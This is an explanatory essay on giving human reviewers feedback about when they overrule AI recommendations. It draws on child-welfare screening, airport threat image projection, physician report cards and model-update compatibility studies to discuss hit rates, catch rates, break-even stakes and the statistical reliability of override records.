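# Feedback on Overrides: Helping Reviewers Learn Where Their Judgment Beats the Model's

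## Overriding a model, and what feedback on overrides might change

In many organisations, an AI model recommends a decision and a person accepts or overrules it. The person is usually there to catch some of the model's mistakes. Feedback on overrides means showing these people how their decisions to overrule the model turned out, in the hope that they will overrule it more wisely.

Call screeners in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, have used such a model since August 2016. The tool helps screeners and their supervisors decide how to respond to reports of suspected child abuse or neglect, according to the county Department of Human Services' page *Allegheny Family Screening Tool*. It computes risk scores for every child connected with a call and shows the screener the highest. In the period that *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020) covers, a score of 18 or more for the risk of removal from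 home marked the call for investigation, and a screener needed a supervisor's approval to decide against investigating.

Suppose a screener takes a call about a family with a score of 19. The caller tells her that the father is in prison and has no contact with the children, and she suspects that much of the score comes from his record. The allegation is minor, so she recommends no investigation, her supervisor agrees, and the case closes. Because nobody investigates, she doesn't find out whether the children are safe or the model was right, and she learns nothing about her own judgment before the next high score. The department notes in *Summarizing Recent Research on Predictive Risk Models in Child Welfare* (2024) that the county doesn't show investigators the score. Their findings should therefore be a fair check on both the model and the screener, but only for calls that are investigated.

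Her position is probably common. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) points out that people outside the laboratory may rarely get prompt, unambiguous confirmation of each piece of advice. People who act on financial, dietary or career advice may wait a long time for the result, and may not recognise it when it comes.

### The terms

An *override* is a final decision that departs from the model's recommendation, and a *reviewer* is the person with the power to make one. Accepting the recommendation for any reason is *deference*. The reviewer may agree, may be in a hurry, or may not want to explain herself to a supervisor. The definition ignores motive because motive is usually invisible. In most workplaces the reviewer sees the recommendation before forming a view, which Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2023), in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*,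 call concurrent assistance. In experiments, people usually decide alone first and revise their answer after seeing the AI's, as they did in 20 of the 22 experimental papers that Raees and Papangelis (2026) reviewed in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*. Researchers can then distinguish people whom the model persuaded from those who agreed with it all along, which they can't do from a log of final decisions.

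When the decision is yes or no, the reviewer can accept a right recommendation, accept a wrong one, override a right one, or override a wrong one. Accepting wrong recommendations is *over-reliance*, and overriding right ones is *under-reliance*. Both terms describe behaviour, whereas trust is an attitude. Raees and Papangelis warn against inferring one from the other, since people may trust a system highly merely because it tends to agree with them.

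Two rates summarise how well a reviewer overrides. The *hit rate* is the share of her overrides that improved on the model's recommendation. The *catch rate* is the share of the model's errors that she overrode correctly. She can reach a 100% hit rate by overriding once a year and being right, but her catch rate will then be near zero. Overriding everything would catch every error, but it would also overturn every correct recommendation. An employer wants *well-placed independence*, which means overriding mainly when the reviewer is more likely than the model to be right.

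The remaining two terms concern confidence. *Calibration* is agreement between stated confidence and actual accuracy. When a well-calibrated person is 70% confident in each of a set of judgments, about 70% of them are right. *Discrimination* is the ability to give higher confidence to one's right judgments than to one's wrong ones. A person can have the first without the second. A screener who is right on 70% of calls and says she is 70% confident in every one is perfectly calibrated but has no discrimination. She knows how often she is right, but she can't use her confidence to choose which calls to decide herself and which to leave to the model. Poor calibration also does harm. *Are You Really Sure?* (Ma, Shi and colleagues, 2024) points out that overconfident people dismiss correct advice and underconfident people rely on wrong advice.

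### Weaker on average, better on some cases

A reviewer who is less accurate than the model may still have good reason to overrule it in some cases. The psychologist Paul Meehl reported in 1954 that simple statistical rules often predict better than experts do, and *Integrating Expert Judgment and Algorithmic Decision Making* (2024) starts from the puzzle of why human judgment is still central to most high-stakes prediction. One explanation is that experts often know things that nobody has entered in the data, as in the example of the imprisoned father.

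A reviewer who is much less accurate than a model on average can still be much more accurate on a few cases. For example, a radiologist might read 70 of 100 scans correctly, while a model reads 85 correctly. For 20 of the patients, she has information about their history that the model lacks, and she is right on 18 of these scans while the model is right on 12. On the other 80, she is right on 52 and the model on 73. If she decides the 20 and leaves the 80 to the model, together they get 18 + 73 = 91 scans right, more than either gets right alone.

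*Auditing for Human Expertise* (2023) makes the same point formally. In its setup, an expert observes X and U, while the algorithm observes only X. The expert may use both so badly that the algorithm predicts far better, and the algorithm may still predict better after a statistician shifts and rescales the expert's predictions to correct for consistent bias. Even then, the expert's predictions can contain information from U about the outcome that no function of X could supply. Comparing the average accuracy of the expert and the algorithm does not measure this added information.

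There is evidence that people judge some cases better than a model does, and that some of these cases can be identified in advance. *The Algorithmic Automation Problem* (2019) compared the error rates of experts and algorithms case by case. It found that each did better on some cases and that the difference was partly predictable. *Human Expertise in Algorithmic Prediction* (Alur, Raghavan and Shah, 2024) found that algorithms classifying X-rays often did better than people on average, but that human judgment could still improve the algorithm's predictions for a group of nearly 30% of patients.

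In these studies, however, the researchers used data on many decisions to find the cases, whereas a reviewer has to recognise them one at a time. A radiologist who overrides the model on the wrong 20 scans makes the results worse, and without feedback she may never find out.

### Four kinds of feedback

Research on feedback predates the current interest in AI, and much of it comes from forecasting, where people have long adjusted the output of statistical programs. Legerstee and Franses (2011), in *Do experts' SKU forecasts improve after feedback?* (an SKU is a single stocked product), sort feedback into types that apply to overrides with little change.

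*Outcome feedback* is the right answer for each case, such as what happened to a family the screener left alone. *Performance feedback* is her accuracy over many cases, such as 45 correct overrides out of her last 100. *Process feedback*, which psychologists call cognitive process feedback, describes how she tends to decide, for instance that she overrides mostly when a family has a long history of earlier reports. *Task information* describes the problem and the model, including which facts go into the score and which kinds of families the model tends to get wrong. Legerstee and Franses concede that this last kind is not really feedback, because it can arrive before the person has judged anything, but employers tend to deliver it along with the others.

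In forecasting, according to Legerstee and Franses, outcome feedback is the most common kind in practice and typically the least effective, because forecasters cannot separate the noise in a single result from a fault in their own method. Screeners face the same problem, since a sensible decision to leave a family alone will sometimes end badly and a careless one will usually end well. Performance feedback averages over such chance results, but the findings on it conflict. In one 1996 laboratory experiment, it was no better than outcome feedback for forecasting a single number, but in later experiments it improved forecasts stated as ranges or probabilities. Process feedback showed no benefit in two experiments from the 1990s. Task information was generally the most effective.

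That ranking may not carry over to overrides of yes/no recommendations, because most of those experiments used students who were predicting quantities. When a reviewer overrides a yes/no recommendation, exactly one of the two parties is right, which isn't so for a sales forecast. A single outcome therefore grades both the reviewer and the model. But a list of outcomes or a hit rate doesn't show what the good overrides had in common, so the reviewer has to work that out herself. Process feedback and task information could help with that, if they are specific enough.

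### Two predictions

A reviewer who sees her record might respond in one of two ways. She might learn which overrides to keep. If she notices that she does well when a caller has told her something the model could not have known, and badly when she is reacting to a general feeling that a score is too high, she might keep overriding only in the first kind of case. Or she might learn that the model is usually right. If her record shows that 45% of her overrides were right, while the model is right 85% of the time, the obvious conclusion is that she should stop overriding.

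The second response can be reasonable. If both kinds of error are equally harmful, overrides in a yes/no task help only when they are right more than half the time. Unequal harms would change that threshold, and a short record makes it hard to tell whether a reviewer meets it. With equal harms, a reviewer whose overrides are right 45% of the time, and who cannot tell the good ones from the bad, should stop overriding. But then her review no longer affects decisions, and any information she has that the model lacks goes unused.

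Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, argue that people could learn to work better with AI. They re-examined 74 studies that had compared people, AI systems and the two in combination. A meta-analysis of those studies had found that combinations did worse, on average, than the better of the person or the AI alone. Berger and colleagues suspected that participants had never had a chance to learn. Only 10 of the 74 studies gave outcome feedback in any condition, and none varied whether people received it.

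Berger and colleagues measure synergy as the performance of the combination minus that of the better party, in standard deviations. Synergy was −0.17 without feedback and 0.12 with it, and neither figure was clearly different from zero. The contrast between them was estimated at 0.34, with a 95% interval from −0.01 to 0.69. It was larger where people also saw explanations of the AI's advice, with synergy at −0.31 without feedback and 0.30 with it. As Berger and colleagues stress, these are comparisons between different studies, and studies that give feedback may differ from the rest in other ways.

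A further difficulty is that a person who accepts every recommendation from a better-performing AI scores exactly zero on this measure, so people can raise a negative score to zero just by deferring. Only a positive score requires well-chosen overrides, and the positive scores remain uncertain. In three studies with trial-by-trial data, Berger and colleagues also found that participants learned to align with a better-performing AI when they had informative signals, but both accounts predict this. The re-analysis therefore gives some reason to think feedback helps, but very little reason to prefer one account of how it helps.

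### Telling the two apart

In an invented example, a model gives yes/no recommendations on 1,000 cases and is right on 850, which leaves 150 errors to catch. Before feedback, reviewers A and B each make 200 overrides, of which 90 are right. Each then receives feedback and works through another 1,000 cases of the same difficulty.

| | Before feedback | Reviewer A, after | Reviewer B, after |
|---|---|---|---|
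| Overrides | 200 | 60 | 110 |
| Right overrides | 90 | 27 | 80 |
| Wrong overrides | 110 | 33 | 30 |
| Hit rate | 45% | 45% | 73% |
| Catch rate (of 150 model errors) | 60% | 18% | 53% |
| Final accuracy | 83.0% | 84.4% | 90.0% |

Each right override adds one correct decision to the model's total and each wrong one takes one away:

final accuracy = (850 + right overrides − wrong overrides) / 1,000

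Before feedback this is (850 + 90 − 110) / 1,000, or 83.0%, so the reviewer was making the model's results slightly worse. Her overrides were right 45% of the time. Someone who overrode at random would be right only 15% of the time, because that is how often the model is wrong, but overrides improve the results only if more than half of them are right.

Both reviewers improve, but A does so only by overriding less. At a hit rate of 45%, every 100 overrides produce 45 gains and 55 losses, so making 140 fewer gives A a net gain of 14 correct decisions. Giving up all 200 would have raised accuracy to 85.0%, the same as using the model with no reviewer, and A has gone 70% of the way there. An employer who tracked only accuracy would consider the feedback a success, even though A now leaves 123 of the model's errors unchallenged, up from 60.

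B has learned something, because B dropped 80 wrong overrides and only 10 right ones, while A dropped 77 wrong ones and 63 right ones. The two now override correct recommendations about equally rarely, 33 times and 30 times in 850, but B catches about three times as many errors. B's accuracy also ends well above the model's 85.0%, which deference alone could not achieve.

Something close to A appears in real data, though feedback did not cause it. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) had 240 people judge whether the asking prices of used cars were reasonable, with advice from an AI that was right on 75% of the listings. One group saw only the AI's overall verdict. Another also saw its separate verdicts from the photographs and from the specifications, with an explanation for each. The second group's final accuracy was higher (66.9% against 61.8%), but it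 caught a smaller share of the AI's errors (35.4% against 43.8%). It also overrode the AI less often, in about 26% of decisions against 35%, and its hit rate works out at 34% against 31%. Mishra and colleagues concluded that the richer display had made people agree with the AI more often whether it was right or wrong, without helping them tell good advice from bad. The drop in the catch rate is less certain than the rise in agreement, because each participant saw only four wrong recommendations and the experiment's four groups did not differ detectably on those. But there is no sign that the richer display helped people catch errors, and even the more accurate group would have been right more often if it had accepted all of the AI's advice.

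Schoeffer and colleagues point out that an intervention can raise accuracy solely by making people follow more recommendations, so one has to separate how much they rely on the model from how well. Judging feedback on overrides therefore requires looking at the hit rate and the catch rate as well as the number of overrides. If overrides become rarer, the hit rate stays the same and the catch rate falls in proportion, the reviewer has learned to defer. If the hit rate rises and the catch rate holds or nearly holds, as B's did, the reviewer has learned where to trust her own judgment. Results in between are likely to be common, because a reviewer who merely grows more cautious will often give up her shakiest overrides first, which raises the hit rate but lowers the catch rate. The useful measure in those cases is how many right overrides disappeared for each wrong one. Final accuracy does not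 show this, though it was the most widely used measure in the experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed.

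## How an override record is built and how much it can show

An override record has one row per case. A complete record has four columns: the reviewer's judgment before she sees the model's recommendation, the recommendation, her final decision, and the right answer. Most software already stores the recommendation and the final decision, but the other two columns take more effort to fill.

### The four columns

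When the decision is yes or no, the first judgment, the recommendation and the final decision can each be right or wrong, which makes eight kinds of row. Raees and Papangelis list all eight. In four of them the reviewer and the model agree from the start, and *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) notes that nobody can infer reliance from these, since the reviewer might have given the same answer without the model. The paper names the other four as follows.

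| First judgment | Recommendation | Final decision | Name |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Wrong | Right | Correct self-reliance |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | Over-reliance |
| Wrong | Right | Right | Correct AI reliance |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | Incorrect self-reliance |

The two self-reliance rows are overrides, one right and one wrong. In the other two rows, the reviewer switched to the model's answer. Over-reliance has a narrower meaning here than usual because it excludes wrong answers the reviewer would have reached on her own. Researchers summarize the table with two rates. *Relative self-reliance* is how often the reviewer kept her answer when she was right and the model was wrong. *Relative AI reliance* is how often she switched when she was wrong and the model was right.

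A log without first judgments still yields the hit rate and the catch rate, but it doesn't show why a reviewer missed an error. Suppose C and D each review 100 cases, and the model is wrong on 15. Each overrides five of the errors and accepts the other ten, so their three-column records look the same. But C had made the same mistake as the model in all ten cases before she saw its advice, while D had been right in all ten and changed her mind. C needs to know more about the cases, while D needs more confidence in her first judgments.

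Researchers can also use a reviewer's first judgment to set a benchmark. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) explains that they can calculate how well someone would do by combining that judgment with the model's recommendation in the best possible way. The reviewer's shortfall from this benchmark measures how much useful information from the two went unused.

However, asking for a first judgment changes how people review. In *Who Goes First?*, Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022) had 19 veterinary radiologists look for 33 possible findings in each of 40 X-rays of dogs. Eleven saw the AI's output from the start, and eight saw it only after recording a provisional diagnosis. When the AI flagged a finding, the first group reported it 71% of the time and the second group 65%. After seeing the AI's output, the second group changed only 70 of their 10,560 diagnoses,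 about 5% of those on which they had disagreed with the AI. On findings where experts tend to agree, the second group was more accurate than the first when the AI was wrong (66% against 62%) and less accurate when it was right (94% against 96%). The differences and the experiment were both small, but the results suggest that people who record their own judgment first are less likely to be swayed by the AI, whether it is right or wrong. Recording a provisional diagnosis took no detectable extra time. An employer who worries about the effect could ask for first judgments on a random sample of cases, though reviewers may behave differently on those cases than on the rest.

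### Where the right answers come from

Later outcomes are the most direct source for the answer column, but they are slow and noisy, someone has to define them, and employers often see them only for some decisions. Few workplaces have outcome data as good as that in *Auditing for Human Expertise*, which examines emergency doctors' decisions to admit or discharge patients with acute gastrointestinal bleeding. The paper counts a patient as needing admission if they required urgent treatment to stop the bleeding, died within 30 days, or went home and returned to hospital within 30 days. A specialist, not the emergency doctor, usually decided on the treatment, and readmissions revealed some of the patients whom the doctors had wrongly sent home.

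When the task is to predict a quantity, whether an override was right depends on how one measures error, even after the outcome is known. *Measuring forecasting accuracy* (2013) examined forecasters' adjustments to statistical forecasts of demand for individual products. On average, the adjustments improved accuracy by the measure the paper recommends but reduced it by some traditional measures.

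Expert panels are faster and can cover cases that have no visible outcome. For the dog X-rays, 10 to 13 radiologists labelled each image independently, and Fogliato and colleagues treated a finding as present if at least half reported it. Experts often disagree, so a panel's majority can be wrong. A panel may also unfairly judge the overrides an employer most wants to keep. If its members read only the file, they don't know what the caller told the screener about the imprisoned father, and they will mark her down for acting on it.

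An employer can avoid both problems by planting cases with known answers among the real ones. The answers are then certain and available at once, but people may not treat planted cases as they treat real ones.

### Planted cases in airport screening

Airports have planted cases on a large scale for years. Their method, *threat image projection*, adds a stored X-ray image of a prohibited item, such as a bomb, gun or knife, to the X-rays of about 1% to 4% of real passengers' bags. A screener who suspects a threat presses a button, and the machine immediately shows whether the item was planted. If it was, she examines the bag again without the added image; if not, staff inspect the bag further. A message also appears when she misses a planted item. The idea is older than airport security. *One year later*, a study of screener training, quotes the psychologist Donald Broadbent discussing it in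 1964 for radar monitors and industrial inspectors. Planting also makes targets less rare, which helps because people tend to miss targets they almost never see.

The largest study of whether the resulting scores are meaningful is Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues' *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* (2025). They analysed 1.2 million planted images shown to 728 screeners at a European airport over four years. A screener's score was the share of planted items she detected.

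*Reliability*, in this literature, is the share of the variation between people's scores that reflects real differences between them and not chance. It rises with the number of events by a rule called the Spearman–Brown formula, which one can write as

reliability = n / (n + M)

Here n is the number of events behind each score, and M is the number at which real differences and chance contribute equally to the variation in scores. M is smaller when people differ more. Buser and colleagues found that the formula fitted the airport's data well. In the first half-year, a screener needed 93 planted items for a reliability of 0.7, 159 for 0.8 and 357 for 0.9, which puts M at about 40. By the eighth half-year, M had doubled and the numbers needed were 189, 324 and 728, though no screener saw 728 planted items in that half-year. By convention, a reliability of 0.7 is enough for a first indication,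 but a score that has consequences for the person, such as compulsory retraining, should have a reliability of at least 0.8 and ideally 0.9.

The scores became less reliable because detection rates rose to around 90%, leaving little difference between screeners. Screeners may have improved at the job or learned to recognize the images, but the data couldn't distinguish between these explanations. An earlier study, *Using Threat Image Projection Data for Assessing Individual Screener Performance*, had recommended pooling many events and using a large, representative library of images.

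Buser and colleagues compared the scores with results from 1,184 covert tests, in which people tried to carry prohibited items through the checkpoint in their bags, to see whether the scores reflect skill with real threats. Screeners who scored one standard deviation higher had nearly 50% higher odds of passing a covert test. But the planted images were easier to detect than the real items, so a screener who detects 90% of planted threats shouldn't expect to detect 90% of real ones. Some planted images are also recognisable as such. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, asked screeners to rate a sample of them. The screeners found visual artefacts in 24%, an unrealistic scenario in 26%, and at least one of these faults in 34%. Planted cases therefore seem good enough for ranking people but less good for measuring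 how many real errors they would catch.

The airport's scores also cover only half of what an override record needs. The detection rate resembles a catch rate, but the system kept no usable count of false alarms, so a screener who stopped every bag would have scored 100%. An employer who planted cases to test overrides would have to include some in which the model's recommendation is right. The share of planted cases with wrong recommendations would also affect the hit rate. In the 1,000-case example, Reviewer B, after feedback, catches 53% of the model's errors and overrides 3.5% of its correct recommendations. If half the planted cases carried a wrong recommendation, about 94% of B's overrides on them would be right, compared with 73% in ordinary work, where the model is wrong only 15% of the time. The employer would need to reweight the planted results to match ordinary work before presenting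 them as a hit rate.

### When an override is worth making

A hit rate means little until one knows what right and wrong overrides are worth. Let G be the gain from a right override, compared with accepting the recommendation, and L the loss from a wrong one. If a reviewer makes n overrides and a share h of them are right, their net value is

n × [hG − (1 − h)L]

This is positive when hG is greater than (1 − h)L, and rearranging gives

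h > L / (G + L)

The expression on the right is the *break-even hit rate*. It is 50% when G and L are equal. If the gain from catching an error is nine times the loss from a wrong override, the rate is 1/(9 + 1), or 10%, and if the loss is nine times the gain, it is 90%.

Applying these stakes to the 1,000-case example changes the conclusion about the feedback. The table gives the net value of all the overrides, in units of the smaller stake.

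| | Break-even | Before feedback | Reviewer A, after | Reviewer B, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal stakes | 50% | −20 | −6 | +50 |
| A caught error is worth nine wrong overrides | 10% | +700 | +210 | +690 |
| A wrong override costs nine caught errors | 90% | −900 | −270 | −190 |

If catching an error gains nine times as much as a wrong override loses, A's overrides were already doing a lot of good at a hit rate of 45%. A lost 490 units of value by giving up 140 of them, although A's accuracy rose. B also ends slightly worse off, because the ten right overrides that B dropped had gained 90 units and the 80 wrong ones had lost only 80. If a wrong override instead loses nine times as much as catching an error gains, neither reviewer should override at all.

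Reducing overrides helps only if the hit rate of the dropped overrides is below the break-even rate. The overrides A dropped were right 45% of the time, so A's change helped only if the break-even rate was above 45%. B dropped 90 overrides, of which ten were right, so B's change helped if the break-even rate was above about 11%. Feedback that removes overrides as poor as B's therefore helps under a much wider range of stakes.

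A job often has two break-even rates, one for each direction of override. A screener who overrules a high score spares a family an investigation if she is right and may leave a child in danger if she is wrong, so her hit rate needs to be high. When she orders an investigation that the model didn't recommend, the stakes are reversed and a low hit rate may be good enough. A record that merges both kinds of override can't show whether either is worthwhile.

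Accuracy can badly mislead when one kind of error does more harm than the other. In *Auditing for Human Expertise*, emergency doctors' decisions to admit or discharge were right for 55% of patients. A rule that admitted only patients above 7 on the Glasgow-Blatchford score, a standard measure of risk from bleeding, would have been right for 79%. But the rule would have sent home 27% of the patients who needed admission, while the doctors sent home about 1% of them.

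### How many overrides it takes

Suppose the break-even is 50%. A standard calculation gives the number of overrides that a reviewer must make before a statistical test is likely to distinguish her true hit rate, p, from that figure. For a two-sided test at the 5% level with an 80% chance of detecting the difference, it is approximately

n = [(1.96 × 0.5 + 0.84 × √(p(1 − p))) / (p − 0.5)]²

This gives about 783 overrides if her true hit rate is 55%, 194 if it is 60% and 47 if it is 70%. A reviewer who makes 20 overrides a month would reach 47 in under three months but would need more than three years to reach 783. By then the cases, the model and her habits may have changed.

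In the 1,000-case example, 90 of 200 overrides were right before feedback, so the true hit rate could be anywhere from about 38% to 52%. That range includes the break-even rate of 50%, so the record doesn't show that the reviewer was below it. A was right on 27 of 60 overrides, which is compatible with a true rate anywhere from 32% to 58%, so A's record is too short to show that A should stop. B was right on 80 of 110, which puts the true rate between about 64% and 81% and is enough to show that B's overrides help.

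Health insurers and hospitals met this difficulty when they began to score individual doctors. In *The Unreliability of Individual Physician "Report Cards"* (1999), Hofer, Hayward and colleagues compared 232 doctors on the hospital stays, clinic visits, laboratory tests and blood sugar of their 3,642 patients with type 2 diabetes. The usual method, averaging by doctor after adjusting for age and sex, attributed 13% of the variation in clinic visits to the doctors. After the researchers allowed for chance and for how ill the patients were, the figure fell to 4%, and it was no higher for any other measure. The reliability of the median doctor's score did not exceed 0.40 on any measure. To reach 0.80, a doctor would have needed more than 100 diabetic patients, but over 90% of the primary care doctors at the health maintenance organisation in the study had fewer than 60.

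Hofer and colleagues also found that doctors who scored worst on their patients' blood-sugar control could greatly improve their scores by dropping the one to three patients with the poorest control. Similarly, reviewers whose hit rates count against them can choose to override only when they feel certain.

Even fairly reliable scores put many people in the wrong category. Adams and Paddock (2016), in *Misclassification Risk of Tier-Based Physician Quality Performance Systems*, used scores for 23,085 doctors to estimate how often this happens when a health system sorts doctors into those above and below a threshold. According to figures quoted in Healthcare Economist's *Can we accurately classify physicians as high vs low quality* (2016), measures of this kind could put more than 10% of doctors on the wrong side when the median reliability was above 0.90, and 20% or more when it was above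 0.70. How much these errors matter depends on how the scores are used, so Hoces de la Guardia, Hwang and colleagues (2018), in *Loss Function-Based Evaluation of Physician Report Cards*, weigh misclassification differently for the different people who read the cards. Similarly, a record too short to justify disciplining a reviewer may still be worth showing her privately.

### Chance patterns and how to discount them

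Short records also create the appearance of learning. Imagine 100 reviewers who each make 20 overrides and have a true hit rate of 50%. By chance alone, about six will get 14 or more right, and about six will get six or fewer. If a manager gives feedback to both groups, each will average about ten right on the next 20 overrides, so the feedback will seem to have helped the bottom six and hurt the top six. This is *regression to the mean*. Extreme scores are partly due to luck, and the luck doesn't carry over. A before-and-after comparison is weak evidence that feedback works unless it includes reviewers with equally poor scores who received none.

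A reviewer who wants to know where to trust her own judgment has to break the record down by type of case, which makes this worse. Suppose her 200 overrides fall evenly into 20 types, ten in each, and her true hit rate is 50% in every type. On average, about two of the 20 types will show at least eight right or at most two right, and there is about a 90% chance that at least one will. She might conclude that she is good at one type of case and bad at another, and change how she works for no reason. It is safer to choose a few types in advance, each for a stated reason. One example is calls in which the screener learned something that the model had no data on. She should then check any pattern on new cases before she relies on it.

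Statisticians deal with small samples by *shrinkage*, which pulls each score towards the average. The less reliable the score, as Hofer and colleagues explain, the further it should move. Suppose that reviewers in general have hit rates around 50%, and that a statistician expresses this as a Beta(20, 20) prior. The prior has the same effect as adding 20 right and 20 wrong overrides to everyone's record. For a reviewer with 14 right out of 20, the estimate becomes

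(14 + 20) / (20 + 40) = 34 / 60 = 57%

Her raw score is 70%, but the estimate puts two-thirds of the weight on the average. If she had been right 140 times out of 200, also 70%, the estimate would be 67%, because it would be based on ten times as much evidence.

The prior should come from data on how much reviewers' true hit rates differ. Beta(20, 20) implies that about two-thirds of those rates lie between 42% and 58%. Its weight of 40 corresponds to M in the reliability formula and happens to match the value of M from the airport's first half-year. Where reviewers differ more widely, the weight should be smaller, so that each reviewer's own record counts for more.

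Shrinkage could make an override record less effective at teaching reviewers. *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (2026) reports that people revise their beliefs about an AI too slowly, after both failures and successes. If they are as slow to revise their beliefs about themselves, a reviewer may discount an estimate that shrinkage has already made cautious, and hardly change her mind. The same paper suggests showing how much evidence people have seen, such as "so far based on 3 examples". An override record could do this by giving the raw count beside the adjusted rate.

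### Testing whether a reviewer adds information

*Auditing for Human Expertise* proposes a test of whether a reviewer knows anything that isn't in the model's inputs, which neither a hit rate nor a comparison of accuracy can show. If she adds nothing, then among cases with the same inputs X, her judgment Ŷ and the outcome Y are statistically independent.

A doctor sees two patients whose model inputs are identical. She admits one and discharges the other, and later only one turns out to have needed admission. No model that uses only those inputs could have told the two patients apart. If the doctor can't either, she will admit the right one half the time. If she admits the right one much more often than that over many such pairs, she must have seen something that isn't in the inputs.

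The test turns this into a calculation:

1. Pair up cases whose inputs are identical or as close as possible.
2. For each pair, flip a coin and swap the two judgments if it comes up heads. Leave the outcomes where they are.
3. Count the errors in the resulting data set, and repeat the swapping many times, for example 1,000.
4. Find the share of the swapped data sets that have no more errors than the real one, counting ties at random. A very small share is evidence that the person has extra information.

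For the doctors, X was the nine patient characteristics used in the Glasgow-Blatchford score, such as pulse, blood pressure and haemoglobin. The data covered 3,617 patients at three hospitals. Among 1,000 pairs of patients with identical inputs, swapping the two decisions made no difference in 956, because either the decisions or the outcomes were the same. Swapping would have added errors in 42 pairs and removed them in two. So when the doctors made different decisions about two seemingly identical patients whose outcomes differed, they matched the decisions to the right patients in 42 of 44 cases. Chance would produce such a result less than once in 1,000 times.

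So the doctors, though less accurate than simple cut-offs on the score, knew something that the score leaves out, possibly from talking to patients. For example, blood thinners make severe bleeding more likely, but the score doesn't include them, and a patient's records may not mention them. The finding also holds however much worse one kind of error is than the other, because swapping a correctly ordered pair always adds one unnecessary admission and one wrong discharge. An employer can therefore run the test before anyone has agreed on G and L.

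The test applies to override records with little change. If the model uses only X, two cases with the same X get the same recommendation, and the test is whether the reviewer overrode the right one. It uses final decisions, so it doesn't need the first column. Running it on first judgments as well would show whether she has information that she doesn't use when she defers to the model.

The test is of limited use for guiding individual reviewers. It needs many matched pairs, and with only 100, the doctors' result was not significant by the usual standard (p = 0.061). Most single reviewers will produce fewer informative pairs than a hospital system does, and close matches are rare when a model has hundreds of inputs. A positive result shows that there is information somewhere in the judgments, but not which overrides to keep. To find the X-rays on which human judgment helps, Alur and colleagues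 looked within groups of cases that the algorithm can't distinguish.

The original test also assumes that the decision doesn't affect the outcome, but many reviewers decide who gets help, which can change the outcome. *Discretion in the Loop* (2025) extends the test to college advisers, who choose which students to support and whose support may change those students' results. If advisers use information that the algorithm lacks, their choices should again be linked to outcomes among students with the same data. In this setting, the link is necessary for expertise but doesn't prove it, because the support itself could produce the link.

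### When the model changes

Each entry in an override record compares the reviewer with a particular version of the model. When the version changes, a habit that used to help can start to do harm. Suppose reviewer B, who catches 80 errors and makes 30 wrong overrides, switches to an update that is right on 900 of the 1,000 cases instead of 850. The update corrects 80 old errors, including 60 that B used to catch, and makes 30 new ones that B doesn't notice. If B still makes the remaining 50 overrides, 20 will be right and 30 wrong. B's hit rate falls from 73% to 40%, and final accuracy falls from 90.0% to 89.0%, although the model has improved by five percentage points.

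*A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) reports an experiment that produced this effect. Online workers judged whether box-like objects were defective, with advice from an AI called Marvin. Accepting correct advice earned 4 cents and accepting wrong advice cost 16. A worker could also reject the advice and have the answer computed, which earned nothing. Rejecting therefore saved 16 cents when the advice was wrong and gave up 4 when it was correct, so it broke even when the chance of error was 4/(16 + 4), or 20%. Marvin was at first wrong exactly 20% of the time, so workers would earn nothing on average whether they always accepted or always rejected. They could profit only by using the results to learn which objects Marvin got wrong, such as blue squares.

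Halfway through the 150 objects, Marvin's accuracy rose from 80% to 85%. For some workers the update was *compatible*, meaning that Marvin made no new kinds of error and might now fail only on small blue squares. Others got an incompatible update, which made Marvin fail on objects it had previously judged correctly. The compatible update raised workers' earnings. Workers who got the incompatible update did worse than those who kept the old, less accurate Marvin, because they had to relearn where it failed. The task was artificial, and by design nobody could know more than Marvin about the objects, so the experiment isolates knowledge of the model's weaknesses from other kinds of expertise.

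Bansal and colleagues measured compatibility as the share of cases the old version of a model got right that the new version also gets right. They trained models to predict reoffending, death in hospital and loan default, first on 200 examples and then on 5,000. Accuracy improved every time, but compatibility ranged from 40% to 76%. They also showed that developers can add a penalty for new errors during training, and can often gain some compatibility while losing little accuracy.

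Language models show the same pattern. *MUSCLE* (2024) found that updates often turned right answers into wrong ones, in more than 60% of cases at worst, and that this was more common when the new version was only slightly better. In *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, Sheng and Lu (2026) studied whether it was possible to predict which answers would go wrong, using six updates to small open models released between 2023 and 2025. On one set of programming problems, the older versions had solved 121 to 296 of those analysed, depending on the model, and the newer versions failed 17 to 40 of these.

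No single warning sign worked for every task. The new model's confidence was the best guide on multiple-choice questions, while measures of how far the two versions' outputs differed helped more often on harder mathematics and programming. Confidence was also much less useful when Sheng and Lu included questions that the old version had answered incorrectly. On one multiple-choice benchmark, the chance that it ranked a spoiled answer as riskier than another answer fell from 82–85% to 59–63%, where 50% is guessing. Present-day models are far more capable than these, so the rates may not carry over. But an employer usually doesn't know in advance which old answers were right, so it can't rely on these signals to identify which parts of a record have expired.

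Reviewers may not notice when an update changes the model. *A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making* (2025) uses the term *update opacity* for the difficulty of seeing how an update has changed a model's outputs, and describes performance dropping after an update until users have relearned the model. Research summarised in *Assessing Policy Updates* (2025) found that users often keep trusting a system even when an update makes it worse, and that merely telling people about an update can help repair trust after failures. An override record should at least store the model's version in each row, and the display should separate results from before and after a change.

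An employer who has kept a reviewer's first judgments can also recover part of an expired record by running the new version of the model on the old cases. Her old final decisions are of little use, because she made them after seeing different advice. But the employer can still use her first judgments and the right answers to see where she and the new version would have disagreed and which would have been right. How well this predicts her future overrides depends on how often she changes her judgment when the model disagrees. The radiologists in Fogliato and colleagues' study revised only about 5% of the diagnoses on which they disagreed with the AI, so their first judgments would have been a good guide to their overrides. The employer must also check that the developer didn't train the new version on the old cases, since it would then look more accurate on them than it will on new ones.

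## Experiments on training people to judge their own accuracy

Psychologists have studied for decades how people use information about their own judgment, which is what a reviewer gets from a record of her overrides. In their experiments, people answer questions or make forecasts, say how sure they are, and then get some form of feedback. Most of the experiments involve no model, so the results show how feedback affects self-knowledge when people aren't also weighing a machine's advice.

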